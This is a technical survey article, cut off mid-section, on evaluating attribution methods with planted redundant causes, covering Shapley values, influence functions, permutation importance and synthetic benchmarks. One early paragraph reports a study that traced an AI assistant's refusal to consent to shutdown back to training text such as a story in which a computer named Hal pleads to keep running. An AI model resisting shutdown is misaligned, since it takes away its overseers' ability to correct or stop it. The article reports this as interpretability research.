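# Testing attribution methods with planted redundant features and training examples

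## Redundant causes and what counts as the right answer

In machine learning, attribution means tracing a model's output to its causes. An attribution method scores each candidate cause by its contribution. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) sorts these methods by whether they score input features, internal components of the model, or training examples. Separate research communities developed the three kinds, but the techniques overlap heavily. Most methods remove something and measure the change, use gradients (the slopes of the output with respect to some quantity), or approximate the model with a simple linear one. All of them have difficulty when the same information is present in several copies. Removing one copy may change nothing even though the information mattered, and different methods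 credit different copies.

A refused loan is a typical case for feature attribution. A model predicts the risk of default from an applicant's age, number of open bank accounts and requested amount, and the applicant wants to know which of these raised the predicted risk. Component attribution examines parts inside the model. For example, a language model should continue "The manager" with "is" rather than "are". To find the neurons responsible, a researcher can replace one neuron's activation (its numerical output) with the value it takes after "The managers" and see whether the preference for "is" weakens. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes this procedure, called activation patching, as typical in the field.

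Training data attribution starts from a query, which is a test input and output whose cause in the training data someone wants to find. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used an AI assistant's refusal to consent to a shutdown as one query. They searched part of the training text for the passages that did most to promote this response. For a model with 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the top passage was science fiction in which a ship's computer called Hal pleads with the crew to stay. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the query but had little to do with its meaning.

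### Planting a cause

With an ordinary model and ordinary data, we can't check whether Hal is the right answer, because the right answer isn't known. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, give this as the reason evaluation is hard, since an explanation can make sense to a person and still be wrong about the model.

An experimenter can test an attribution method by planting a cause in the data. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, imagine X-ray images from a general hospital and a cancer centre that prints a small timestamp in the corner of its images. Most of the cancer cases come from the centre, so a model can learn to predict cancer from the timestamp. An experimenter who adds such a mark knows which pixels it occupies and how it relates to the label, and can check whether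 the attribution method highlights those pixels.

The model may have ignored the planted feature. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for explanation methods, gives a general version of this objection and credits it to Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer. Suppose the labels depend only on features A and B, but A is correlated with C and B with D. A model trained on these data may base its predictions on C and D and still be very accurate. An attribution method that picks out C and D would then describe the model correctly, but a benchmark that counts only A and B as the right answer would score it as wrong.

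This happens in practice. Zhou and colleagues re-examined an earlier dog-versus-bird dataset in which the background matched the label perfectly. Its makers had declared the background the only correct attribution, but a model trained on it did well on the background alone and equally well on the animal alone. For *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) designed images in which the relevant features were objects in the centre and at the edge. Their network reached 100% training accuracy using only the objects at the edge.

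There are several ways to make a model use the intended features. Agarwal and colleagues generate features that are independent of one another within well-separated clusters, and prove that any accurate model must then follow the labelling rule. Zhou and colleagues scramble the labels before they add the mark. If each label in a two-class problem keeps its value with probability *r*, a classifier that ignores the mark has an expected accuracy of at most max(*r*, 1 − *r*). At *r* = 0.5 that is chance, so any accuracy above chance comes from the mark. They trained 100 bird classifiers this way, of which 70 passed 95% accuracy. None of the five attribution methods they tried consistently placed all of its score on the altered region. The best of them, SHAP, placed 69% there on average when the region covered 40% of the image, compared with about 40% if the score were scattered at random. *AttributionLab*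 goes furthest and sets the network's weights by hand, so that the network counts pixels of given colours and every foreground pixel counts equally.

These designs supply a firm answer by removing the redundancy. Independent features have no copies, complete relabelling leaves one informative cue, and removing any relevant pixel changes the pixel counter's output. A test of redundant causes has to keep the copies, so its designer must decide what counts as the right answer.

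### Truth about the data, the model and retraining

The truth about the data is which features determine the label in the process that generated the data. The truth about the model is which features or components a given trained model uses. The truth about retraining is how retraining the model on altered data changes its output. With a single cue and no copies, the three tend to coincide and are easy to confuse.

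Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) distinguished the first two in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. They compared two versions of one attribution method that fill in missing features differently. Marginal perturbation draws values without regard to the other features, while conditional perturbation draws values given the others. One test model predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, without access to body mass index. The marginal version gave body mass index no credit, which is correct if the attribution is meant to describe the model. The conditional version gave it some, because it is correlated with features that the model did use.

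Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional rankings depends on the purpose, and they give an experiment in favour of each. In a model of loan defaults, they set each applicant's highest-ranked features to average values. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster, which is what a refused applicant would care about. They then took real gene expression data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000, plus noise. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes. The fitted model was sparse and tended to keep one gene from a correlated group, so a faithful account of the model would miss genes that a biologist wants to find.

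Sometimes a benchmark can establish only the relative importance of a feature. Yang and Kim pasted objects such as dogs into photographs of scenes and trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. Nobody knows how much the object matters to either network, but it should matter more to the one that names objects. Erasing the objects confirmed this, reducing that network's accuracy to chance without lowering the scene network's.

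Retraining can give yet another answer. Zhou and colleagues describe a model that uses only feature *x*₁, although another feature, *x*₂, would have worked as well. If *x*₁ is deleted before retraining, the new model reaches the same accuracy with *x*₂. This shows that a retrained model can do without *x*₁, but not that the original model didn't use it.

For training examples, retraining is the natural standard, since an example affects a model only through training. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, judge a method by how well its scores predict the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the data, which they call the linear datamodeling score. However, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, point out that an example's influence can vary substantially between training runs on identical data, because of random starting parameters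 and the order of the examples. Influence is therefore best measured as an average over runs, and halving the error of that average takes about four times as many runs.

### Two copies and an OR rule

The smallest case of redundancy has two copies and a rule: the output is 1 if either copy is present and 0 if neither is. The copies could be two columns of a table, two neurons or two documents that state the same fact. Write *v*(*S*) for the output when only the items in the set *S* are present. For documents, this means the output of a model trained on *S*. Then

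$$v(\varnothing)=0,\qquad v(\{1\})=v(\{2\})=v(\{1,2\})=1.$$

The leave-one-out effect of item *i* is the change in output when that item alone goes missing from the full set *N*:

$$\mathrm{LOO}(i)=v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\}).$$

Removing copy 1 while keeping copy 2 lowers the output by *v*({1,2}) − *v*({2}) = 1 − 1 = 0, and removing only copy 2 also lowers it by 0. Adding copy 1 to the empty set raises the output by *v*({1}) − *v*(∅) = 1, and so does adding copy 2. Both copies are therefore irrelevant when measured by removal, but each accounts for the entire output when measured by addition.

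The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, averages an item's marginal contribution over all orders in which the items could arrive:

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{|N|!}\sum_{R}\left[v(S_i^R\cup\{i\})-v(S_i^R)\right],$$

where *R* runs over the orders and $S_i^R$ is the set of items that come before *i* in order *R*. Two copies have two orders. If copy 1 comes first it contributes 1 and copy 2 contributes 0; if copy 2 comes first the contributions swap. The average is one half each. These scores add up to 1, the whole difference between having both copies and having neither. The leave-one-out effects add up to 0 and the add-one effects to 2.

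It helps to set this beside an AND rule, where the output is 1 only if both items are present.

| Change in output | OR rule | AND rule |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one item from the pair | 0 | 1 |
| Add one item to nothing | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each item | ½ | ½ |
| Remove both items | 1 | 1 |

Each item's Shapley value is one half under both rules, although one item is enough under OR and both are needed under AND. This is a fair division of the credit, but it doesn't show which rule produced it. The Shapley interaction index, which Hammoudeh and Lowd describe for groups of training examples, does distinguish the two rules. For this pair it reduces to *v*({1,2}) − *v*({1}) − *v*({2}) + *v*(∅), which is −1 for OR and +1 for AND.

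Much of the disagreement between methods goes away once one specifies the question. The leave-one-out effect shows whether a particular copy is necessary, and under OR neither copy is. The output still depends on the information the copies share, but one has to remove both to see this, which is a leave-group-out effect. A leave-one-out effect of 0 therefore doesn't show that the output is independent of that information. Zhou and colleagues make this criticism of tests that delete features one at a time, because whichever input of an OR is deleted first looks useless.

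Mueller finds the same mistake in research on neural networks and explains it with an example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and the rocks hit it together. The bottle would have shattered without Suzy's rock and also without Billy's, yet it would be odd to conclude that neither rock broke it. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Testing every combination of components would detect it, but *n* components have 2ⁿ combinations. To avoid running that many tests, Mueller suggests injecting a component's activation where it is absent, as well as removing it where it is present. In the OR example, injection is the add-one test, and it identifies both copies. Mueller concedes that nobody had yet shown exact overdetermination in a large language model. Similar components usually add to one another's effects, in which case removing one of them does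 change the result.

*Which copy did the model use?* is harder to answer. Two programs can both obey the OR rule but read the copies differently. One reads both copies and takes the larger value. The other reads copy 1 and turns to copy 2 only if copy 1 is missing. Both programs have the same values of *v*, so any score computed from *v* alone is the same for both. Yet when both copies are present, the second program never reads copy 2. Philosophers call this preemption. In the rock example, it is the case where Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's hits nothing. Mueller expects simple removal to find the component that acts first and miss its backup. That seems right when the backup makes up for only part of the loss. Here the backup is complete, so removing copy 1 leaves the output at 1, and finding out which copy was used requires inspecting the program's internal steps.

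Some methods do favour one copy. *MCIR* (2026) presents a feature attribution method that keeps more of the score on a designated original column when near-duplicates are added. According to the paper, however, the method cannot tell statistically identical copies apart unless someone supplies a tie-breaking rule or some other asymmetry.

Researchers disagree about whether an attribution method should distinguish between duplicate training examples. In their comparison of the three kinds of attribution, Zhang and colleagues criticize leave-one-out for giving duplicates identical scores. The Shapley value, however, has a symmetry axiom that requires identical scores for items that contribute equally. Both positions are reasonable. Two identical documents used at different points in training may have changed the parameters by different amounts, and a history of the run should record that difference.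 But the difference has no obvious use in predicting what would happen if one of the documents were missing.

### Influence functions

Leave-one-out effects for *n* training examples take *n* + 1 training runs, and exact Shapley values can take 2ⁿ. Influence functions replace the retraining with calculus. Suppose training has found the parameters *θ*\* that minimise the average loss (the model's error) over *N* examples, and let *f* be the quantity of interest on the query, such as the loss on a particular answer. Grosse and colleagues derive how *f* responds to a small increase in the weight of training example *z*:

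$$\mathcal{I}_f(z)=-\nabla_\theta f(\theta^*)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta^*).$$

The rightmost term, the training gradient ∇L, gives the direction in which the example pushes the parameters. The inverse of the Hessian *H*, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, converts that push into a movement, which is larger in directions where the loss curves less. The query gradient ∇f converts the movement into a change in *f*. Removing an example corresponds to a weight change of −1/*N*, so *f* changes by about −1/*N* times the influence. The leave-one-out effect, defined above as the full output minus the reduced one, has the opposite sign, so it is about 1/*N* times the influence. This estimate requires no retraining.

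Inverting *H* exactly is infeasible for a large network. EK-FAC, which Grosse and colleagues scaled up to 52 billion parameters, approximates the curvature of each layer as a product of two much smaller matrices, then corrects the eigenvalues, which measure the curvature along each direction. TRAK, from Park and colleagues, replaces the network with a simpler model built on randomly compressed gradients and applies a formula known to work for logistic regression. Both approaches are in current use. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) uses EK-FAC to trace a language model's grammar to its training sentences, while *Under the Influence* (2026) omits the eigenvalue correction because including it did not clearly improve the attributions.

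Influence functions have two problems that a better approximation of the curvature does not fix. Their derivation assumes that there is a single best set of parameters and that training has reached it, but neural networks usually have many good sets, and training usually stops before reaching one. Grosse and colleagues accept that influence functions match real retraining poorly for this reason. The scores instead approximate a more local change, in which the model adjusts to the reweighted example while staying close to its existing parameters and predictions.

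The other problem, which Park and colleagues note, is that influence functions are first-order approximations, so they treat the effect of a group as the sum of its members' effects. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that related training examples often have a larger effect together than that sum. Two copies under the OR rule are the extreme case, since their leave-one-out effects sum to 0 but removing both changes the output by 1.

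## Two correlated columns: shuffling a feature alone or given the others

The two copies in the OR example were exact. Columns in a real table are more often partial copies, like height and weight, and their correlation ρ measures how closely they move together. A common way to score a column is permutation importance, which measures how much the trained model's error grows when we shuffle that column's values among the rows and leave the other columns unchanged. This kind of shuffle is a marginal perturbation.

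Hooker and Mentch (2019) argue in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that this procedure can give badly misleading results for a flexible model with correlated columns. They support this with a simulation whose right answer is known. Later work usually cites the 2021 journal version, which added Siyu Zhou as an author.

### The simulation

Each row has ten features, all uniform between 0 and 1, and an outcome

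$$y=x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5+0\,x_6+0.5\,x_7+0.8\,x_8+1.2\,x_9+1.5\,x_{10}+\varepsilon,$$

where ε is normal noise with standard deviation 0.1. The features are independent except for *x*₁ and *x*₂, which a Gaussian copula ties together. That means drawing two normal variables with correlation ρ and converting each to its percentile, so that each feature stays uniform but the two rise and fall together. Since all ten features have the same spread, the sizes of the coefficients give the right ranking. Features *x*₃, *x*₄ and *x*₅ have the same coefficient as the correlated pair, so any systematic difference between their scores and those of *x*₁ and *x*₂ comes from the correlation.

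Hooker and Mentch fitted three models to 2,000 rows: a linear regression, a random forest (an average of many decision trees, each grown on a random resample of the data) and a neural network with 20 hidden units. They averaged the rankings over repeated simulations. When ρ was 0, permutation importance ranked the features correctly for all three models. When ρ was 0.9, it still did so for the linear regression, but for the forest and the network it ranked *x*₁ and *x*₂ above *x*₃, *x*₄ and *x*₅, and often above *x*₉, which has a larger coefficient.

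In another version, *x*₁ and *x*₂ had lower coefficients of 0.8, so both should have ranked below *x*₃, *x*₄ and *x*₅. In small samples, even modest correlations pushed them above the other three. More data eliminated this error when the correlation was weak, but only reduced it when the correlation was strong, and some error remained at 5,000 rows.

They then tried measures that keep the model away from unrealistic rows. Conditional importance replaces *x*₁ with a value drawn from its distribution given the other features, which is known in this simulation. Drop-and-relearn deletes the column and trains a new model, while permute-and-relearn shuffles the column and trains a new model on the shuffled data. These measures agreed on the ranking for all three kinds of model. As ρ rose, the scores of *x*₁ and *x*₂ fell, whereas they had risen under ordinary shuffling.

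### Extrapolation

Hooker and Mentch attribute the inflated scores to extrapolation. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are strongly correlated, the training data contain almost no rows in which one is high and the other low. Shuffling *x*₁ produces many such rows, and the model has to make predictions for them. In their example, a medical model includes both sex and pregnancy status, and shuffling pregnancy status creates records of pregnant men.

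In a smaller experiment, Hooker and Mentch trained random forests on 200 rows where the outcome was *x*₁ plus noise. The other feature, *x*₂, was irrelevant but had a copula correlation of 0.9 with *x*₁. Near the data, the forest's predictions depended almost entirely on *x*₁. In the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low, they depended on both. A tree predicts by averaging the training rows in one rectangular region, and a region that reaches into an empty corner gets its rows from one end of the data or the other. Some trees therefore averaged rows with a similar *x*₁ and others averaged rows with a similar *x*₂. Shuffling *x*₂ moves many rows into those corners, which changes their predictions and makes *x*₂ appear to matter. With neural networks, the problem was that networks trained on different samples disagreed with one another much more away from the data than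 near it.

This doesn't fully account for the main simulation, in which *x*₁ and *x*₂ both matter and both gain importance. Hooker and Mentch add that two correlated columns that push the outcome the same way give a stronger joint signal, so the trees split on them more often. Linear regression avoids the problem because its slopes are the same everywhere, including where there is no data.

The forest in the smaller experiment responds to *x*₂ in the corners, so a positive score for *x*₂ is accurate as a description of the forest. It is wrong as a description of how the outcome arises, though the forest and the true process would differ noticeably on hardly any real rows.

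### The linear case

With a linear model one can work out exactly what each measure should give. Let *f*(*x*) = Σ*β*ⱼ*x*ⱼ and *y* = *f*(*x*) + ε. Every feature is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, *x*₁ and *x*₂ have correlation ρ, and the rest are independent. Replace *x*₁ with some other value *x*₁′. The noise is unrelated to both values, so the cross terms vanish and the expected squared error rises by

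$$\beta_1^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(x_1-x_1')^2\big].$$

Everything now depends on how far the replacement tends to lie from the original. Under marginal perturbation, *x*₁′ is independent of *x*₁ and also has variance 1, so the expected squared distance is 1 + 1 = 2:

$$I_{\text{marginal}}=2\beta_1^2.$$

The correlation has dropped out. Under conditional perturbation, *x*₁′ comes from the distribution of *x*₁ given *x*₂, which has mean ρ*x*₂ and variance 1 − ρ². The original value is itself a draw from that distribution, so the expected squared distance is twice its variance:

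$$I_{\text{conditional}}=2\beta_1^2(1-\rho^2).$$

At ρ = 0.9, the factor 1 − ρ² is 0.19, so conditional importance is 19% of the marginal score. As ρ approaches 1, conditional importance goes to zero, however large the coefficient.

Retraining without *x*₁ gives half the conditional score. The new regression uses *x*₂ in its place, so the coefficient on *x*₂ changes from *β*₂ to *β*₂ + ρ*β*₁. It loses only the part of *x*₁ that *x*₂ can't predict, which increases the mean squared error by *β*₁²(1 − ρ²). Shuffling *x*₁ before retraining gives the same score in large samples, because the coefficient on the shuffled column is then close to zero.

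| Importance of *x*₁, in multiples of *β*₁² | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal permutation | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Conditional permutation | 2 | 1.5 | 0.38 |
| Drop or permute, then relearn | 1 | 0.75 | 0.19 |

Suppose both coefficients are 1 and ρ is 0.9. Dropping either column alone before retraining raises the error by 0.19. Dropping both raises it by the variance of *x*₁ + *x*₂, which is 2 + 2ρ = 3.8, or twenty times as much. This is a milder version of the OR rule, in which each leave-one-out effect is small even though the leave-group-out effect is large. Hooker and Mentch say the most reliable diagnostic they know of is to remove or permute pairs of features together and then retrain.

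Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, calculated the true conditional scores for the ten-feature simulation. The scores for *x*₁ and *x*₂ fall by about four fifths, from 0.1667 at ρ = 0 to 0.0332 at ρ = 0.9. At ρ = 0.9, both features score lower than *x*₇, which has half their coefficient.

Borgonovo and colleagues then refitted the same three kinds of model. Ordinary shuffling inflated the correlated pair's scores only for the random forest. For the neural network, which explained about 99% of the variance, the scores stayed close to what they were without the correlation. The inflation that Hooker and Mentch found in networks therefore does not always occur, and it probably depends on how a particular network behaves away from its data.

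Their own remedy converts each column to normal scores, predicts it from the others, shuffles only the prediction errors and converts back. This almost reproduced the true conditional scores for the regression and the network, but the forest's estimates varied more. The simulation is a favourable test because its data have the Gaussian copula that the method assumes.

### Credit for a column the model never reads

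Conditional perturbation does something else when one uses it to compute Shapley values. Take the model *f* = *x*₁, with a second feature *x*₂ that the model ignores but that has correlation ρ with *x*₁. Both features again have mean 0 and variance 1. For a given row, let *v*(*S*) be the average prediction when only the features in *S* are known. Three of the four values are the same under either kind of perturbation:

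$$v(\varnothing)=0,\qquad v(\{1\})=x_1,\qquad v(\{1,2\})=x_1.$$

The value for *x*₂ alone differs. Under marginal perturbation, knowing *x*₂ doesn't affect the values drawn for *x*₁, so *v*({2}) is the plain average of *x*₁, which is 0. Under conditional perturbation *v*({2}) is the average of *x*₁ given *x*₂, which is ρ*x*₂. The Shapley value of *x*₂ averages its contribution over the two possible orders:

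$$\phi_2=\tfrac12\big[v(\{2\})-v(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(\{1,2\})-v(\{1\})\big].$$

The last bracket is zero in both cases, so marginal Shapley gives *x*₂ nothing and conditional Shapley gives it ρ*x*₂/2. If ρ is 0.9 and both features equal 1, conditional Shapley splits the prediction of 1 into 0.55 for *x*₁ and 0.45 for *x*₂, even though deleting *x*₂ from the model's code would not change any output.

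*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025) averages the squares of these values over the data to get one score per feature. At ρ = 0.9 the scores are 0.39 for *x*₁ and 0.20 for *x*₂, and they become equal as ρ approaches 1. Conditional permutation importance correctly gives *x*₂ zero, since replacing the value of a feature with coefficient 0 can't change a prediction. Both conditional methods reduce the credit given to correlated features that the model uses, but only conditional Shapley also gives credit to correlated features that the model doesn't use.

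### The dispute over which score to use

People who prefer marginal scores want to describe the function. In the linear case these scores follow the coefficients, and an unused column gets zero, which Zhu and Apley think any measure for interpreting a fitted model should guarantee. People who prefer marginal scores object that conditional scores depend on facts outside the model, and they consider the deflation of important features at least as serious as extrapolation. This deflation matters most if the correlation might later break. If someone gains independent control over *x*₁, moving it by one unit will change the prediction by *β*₁, whatever its conditional score was.

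People who prefer conditional scores want to describe the information in the data, and they object that marginal scores depend on predictions for rows that never occur. Borgonovo and colleagues give an example from the Boston housing data, where the average house value is about 22.5. They fitted a linear regression with interaction terms, which predicted 6.0 for a house whose actual value was 8.8. SHAP, a popular method for estimating Shapley values, assigned the property tax rate a score of 448 for that prediction, which large negative scores for other features offset. The calculation had averaged over artificial rows, and the model predicted values around −1,000 for some of them. In the same model, a zoning variable had the highest permutation importance under ordinary shuffling, about 220, but its importance was 0.72 under their restricted shuffling.

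Defenders of conditional scores can also say that the deflation is correct. If *x*₂ already supplies most of what *x*₁ would add, there is little reason to keep collecting *x*₁, and retraining confirms this. When Hooker and Mentch modelled hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features, temperature ranked high under ordinary shuffling but low under permute-and-relearn. They think the second ranking is safer for selecting features, but it doesn't show that temperature has little effect on rentals, because other columns may carry much of the same information.

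Conditional perturbation is also difficult in practice because it needs the distribution of one feature given all the others, which analysts rarely know. One common approach groups rows that are similar in the correlated features and shuffles values only within each group. Zhu and Apley point out that with many such features, the groups must be broad to contain enough rows, so shuffling within them may still make the model extrapolate.

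Chen and colleagues' advice to choose by purpose still seems right, and the linear case suggests how to apply it. The model's behaviour on unfamiliar rows matters if the correlation between the columns could break down when the model is in use, and is mostly irrelevant if the correlation will hold. Computing both scores also helps. From a marginal score of 2*β*² and a conditional score of 0.38*β*², one can infer that the model relies on the feature and that another column largely duplicates it. Neither score is enough to infer both.

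### XAI-Bench

Checking a conditional Shapley method against the right answer requires the model's average prediction given every possible subset of the features. A real dataset seldom has enough rows that match a given combination of values. Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, get round this by generating the features from known distributions, mainly the multivariate normal. Suppose the features in group *B* are known and those in group *A* are missing. The missing ones are then also normal, with mean and covariance

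$$\mu_A+\Sigma_{AB}\Sigma_{BB}^{-1}(x_B-\mu_B),\qquad \Sigma_{AA}-\Sigma_{AB}\Sigma_{BB}^{-1}\Sigma_{BA}.$$

For two features with variance 1, these reduce to the ρ*x*₂ and 1 − ρ² of the linear case. A program can draw any number of sets of missing values, run the model on each and average the predictions. This works for any model, because only the features need to be Gaussian. The resulting library, XAI-Bench, compares each method's scores with Shapley values computed this way and applies four other measures of quality.

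One test used a neural network and features with a pairwise correlation of 0.5. The scores from SHAP, which treats features as independent, had a correlation of 0.81 with the true conditional Shapley values. The correlation was 0.93 for SHAPR, a variant that allows for dependence, and near 0 for random scores. Another measure, faithfulness, is the correlation between a method's scores and the changes in prediction when each feature in turn is replaced with a value conditioned on the others. Faithfulness generally fell as the features became more correlated. LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each prediction, lost up to about 90% of its faithfulness when the correlation reached 0.99.

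Part of that decline comes from the choice of standard. Both measures' definitions use conditional perturbation, whereas SHAP's usual calculation uses marginal perturbation. In the example with the unused column, a perfect marginal method would give *x*₂ an attribution of zero, which would lower the method's score. Liu and colleagues are aware of this, and their library can switch to the marginal standard.

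The measures can also rate the same method differently. Liu and colleagues simulated a wine-quality dataset with the same correlations as the real one and explained a decision tree trained on it. SHAPR came closest to the true Shapley values, with a correlation of 0.945. But on a measure that deletes the top-ranked features and retrains the model, it scored 0.549, worse than the 0.698 for random scores. Liu and colleagues warn that retraining can mislead when features are highly correlated.

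### Detecting extrapolation, or taking smaller steps

Ordinary shuffling takes little compute, so it would be useful to know when to trust it. *TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) proposes a test for random forests, where each tree's prediction comes from the training rows in the leaf where a new row lands. The test shuffles a column and measures the average distance between each altered row and the training rows in its leaves. Some distance is normal even for an independent column, so the test adds a column of random numbers before training as a baseline. A low p-value means that shuffling the real column moved rows further from the training rows in their leaves than shuffling the random column did.

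They first tried the test on 500 rows with eight features, two of which had a correlation of 0.75. Those two had p-values between 0.0001 and 0.0002, while the median p-values for the independent features were well above 0.5. The test also flagged the sine and cosine of the same random angle, which are uncorrelated but strongly dependent. In these designs the dependent features also had a wider spread than the others, which alone could have increased the distances.

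Another simulation is more convincing because all eight features had the same spread. Six formed two blocks of three, with correlation 0.75 inside each block, and two were independent. Ordinary shuffling ranked the independent features last, while conditional importance ranked them first. TRIP flagged only the six correlated features. In a variant where one block had a correlation of only 0.25, its p-values were mostly between 0.3 and 0.8, and shuffling barely inflated its scores.

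TRIP becomes less effective as the number of columns increases, because distances between points grow more similar in many dimensions. Foote and Krizanc suggest first merging the columns into a few combinations. They reduced 630 genes from a prostate cancer study to seven components, which meant scoring groups of genes instead of single ones. TRIP also detects only extrapolation. It can't show whether the conditional score, which Foote and Krizanc treat as the truth, is the one a user needs.

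Zhu and Apley aim to keep the marginal answer without creating the strange rows. Their method builds on accumulated local effects (ALE). To score *x*₁, it divides the range of *x*₁ into narrow intervals. For each row in an interval, it computes how much the prediction changes when *x*₁ moves from the lower edge to the upper edge and the other features keep that row's values. *x*₁ therefore changes by at most the width of an interval in any row. The method averages these changes within each interval and adds the averages up along the range to get a curve for the effect of *x*₁. The variance of this curve is the importance score. For a linear model, the curve is a straight line with slope *β*₁, so the score is *β*₁² at any correlation. To include interactions, Zhu and Apley join the individual changes into many separate curves instead of averaging them, and take the variance across all the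 curves.

They tested this on two features that lay almost on the line *x*₁ = *x*₂, with a correlation of about 0.97. The outcome was *x*₁ + *x*₂² plus noise, and they trained neural networks on 100 samples of 200 rows each. On a square-root scale, the correct scores are about 0.29 for *x*₁ and 0.30 for *x*₂. ALE averaged 0.288 and 0.307, with standard deviations across runs of just over 0.03. Marginal Shapley averaged 0.301 and 0.328, but its standard deviations were 0.067 and 0.132. In its most lopsided run, marginal Shapley scored *x*₁ at 0.689 and *x*₂ at 0.005, while the most lopsided ALE scores were 0.202 and 0.379.

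Zhu and Apley attribute the extra variation to extrapolation, which is probably the main cause. Networks trained on different samples may also differ in how much they rely on each of two near-duplicate columns, and a score that is faithful to the model should reflect that. ALE cannot entirely avoid extrapolation either. If the columns were exact copies, even a tiny change to one of them alone would create a combination of values that never occurs in the data, and the training set would not determine the model's response to it.

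Whether ALE succeeds also depends on what it is meant to measure. Borgonovo and colleagues built two importance scores from ALE and tested them on the ten-feature simulation at ρ = 0.9. One gave *x*₁ and *x*₂ the same importance as *x*₃, *x*₄ and *x*₅, as if there were no correlation. They count this as a miss because they wanted to measure conditional importance, but the result is exactly right by Zhu and Apley's standard.

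### Tabular foundation models

The simulations so far mostly test whether a score describes a model or the data correctly. One can also fix the scoring method and test which kind of model leads to the right scores. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, November 2026) does this by comparing two tabular foundation models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, with three kinds of boosted trees (sequences of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it) and with the elastic net, a penalised linear regression. A tabular foundation model is pretrained on many tables and predicts rows of a new table by taking its labelled rows as context, without any training on that table.

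Their data contain two kinds of planted duplicate. In a redundant pair, the outcome depends on the average of the two columns. A proxy is correlated with a column that affects the outcome but has no effect of its own. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen define several versions of importance and calculate the true value of each from Gaussian formulas. One is the variance in the outcome that a column explains by itself. They call this marginal importance, but it has nothing to do with marginal perturbation and corresponds to the add-one test in the OR example. Conditional importance is what the column adds once all the others are known, and Shapley importance is the column's Shapley value. For a linear outcome with coefficients of 1 and ρ = 0.9, their formulas give these values:

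| Variance explained | Each column of a redundant pair | Column with a proxy | The proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| By itself | 0.903 | 1 | 0.81 |
| After all other columns | 0.048 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Shapley | 0.475 | 0.595 | 0.405 |

A redundant column's score thus goes from nearly the top of the scale to nearly the bottom on the same data. The proxy's Shapley score of 0.405 is not an error here, because the score is meant to measure information about the outcome rather than a model's use of the column.

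The full design crossed 200 or 1,000 rows, 10 or 50 columns, correlations of 0, 0.5 and 0.9, and four types of outcome, with 50 simulated datasets for each of the 48 combinations. The foundation models did best at measuring what a column explains by itself. For nonlinear outcomes, TabPFN-3 identified 94% of the relevant columns on average and TabICLv2 91%, compared with 77% to 85% for the boosted trees. This comparison put the boosted trees at a disadvantage, because their single-column models reused settings tuned for the full table and may have overfitted.

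When conditional importance was estimated by dropping each column and refitting, the foundation models usually ranked the columns better. With nonlinear outcomes, their average rank correlation with the truth was 0.81 to 0.82, compared with 0.74 to 0.78 for the trees. They did worse in one of the hardest settings, which had 1,000 rows, 50 columns, a correlation of 0.9 and an outcome made only of interactions. TabPFN-3 found 67% of the relevant columns in that setting and TabICLv2 found 57%, while the boosted trees averaged 75%. The elastic net found nearly all the relevant columns when the outcome was linear but only 37% on average when the outcome was made of interactions, because no scoring method can recover a relationship that the model failed to learn.

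The foundation models and the trees were about equal on Shapley importance. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen estimated these scores with conditional perturbation, drawing the missing values from the Gaussian distribution that generated the data. An analyst working with a real table would have to estimate that distribution first.

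## Groups of interchangeable columns in boosted trees

If a table contains near-duplicate columns, training the same kind of model twice can produce two models that predict equally well but rely on different copies. Importance scores that correctly describe each model will then change from one training run to the next. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) studied this problem in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*. They trained boosted trees with XGBoost and scored the columns with the marginal version of SHAP.

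### The testbed

Each dataset has 5,000 rows and 50 columns in ten groups of five. Columns in the same group have correlation ρ with one another, and different groups are unrelated. The outcome is

$$y=\sum_{g=1}^{10}\beta_g\,\bar z_g+\varepsilon,$$

where $\bar z_g$ is the average of the five columns in group *g* and ε is normal noise with standard deviation 0.5. The group coefficients *β*_g fall from 2.0 to 0.1 over nine groups, and the tenth is 0. Since each column enters the outcome with coefficient *β*_g/5, the designated right answer is an equal split within each group.

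Caraker and colleagues ran each method 50 times on freshly generated data and ranked the columns by average absolute SHAP value in each run. They measured a method's stability as the average rank correlation between all pairs of its 50 rankings.

This measure changes little when columns swap places within a group. If the ten groups kept their places and the order inside each were completely random, two rankings would still have an average correlation of about 0.99. A score well below that means that columns also moved past those from other groups. This can happen when one copy receives most of its group's credit and the other four drop below the columns of a weaker group.

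### How one column gets ahead

Each new tree in a boosted model fits the residuals, the differences between the actual outcomes and the model's predictions so far. The model then adds the new tree's prediction, multiplied by a fraction called the learning rate, *η*.

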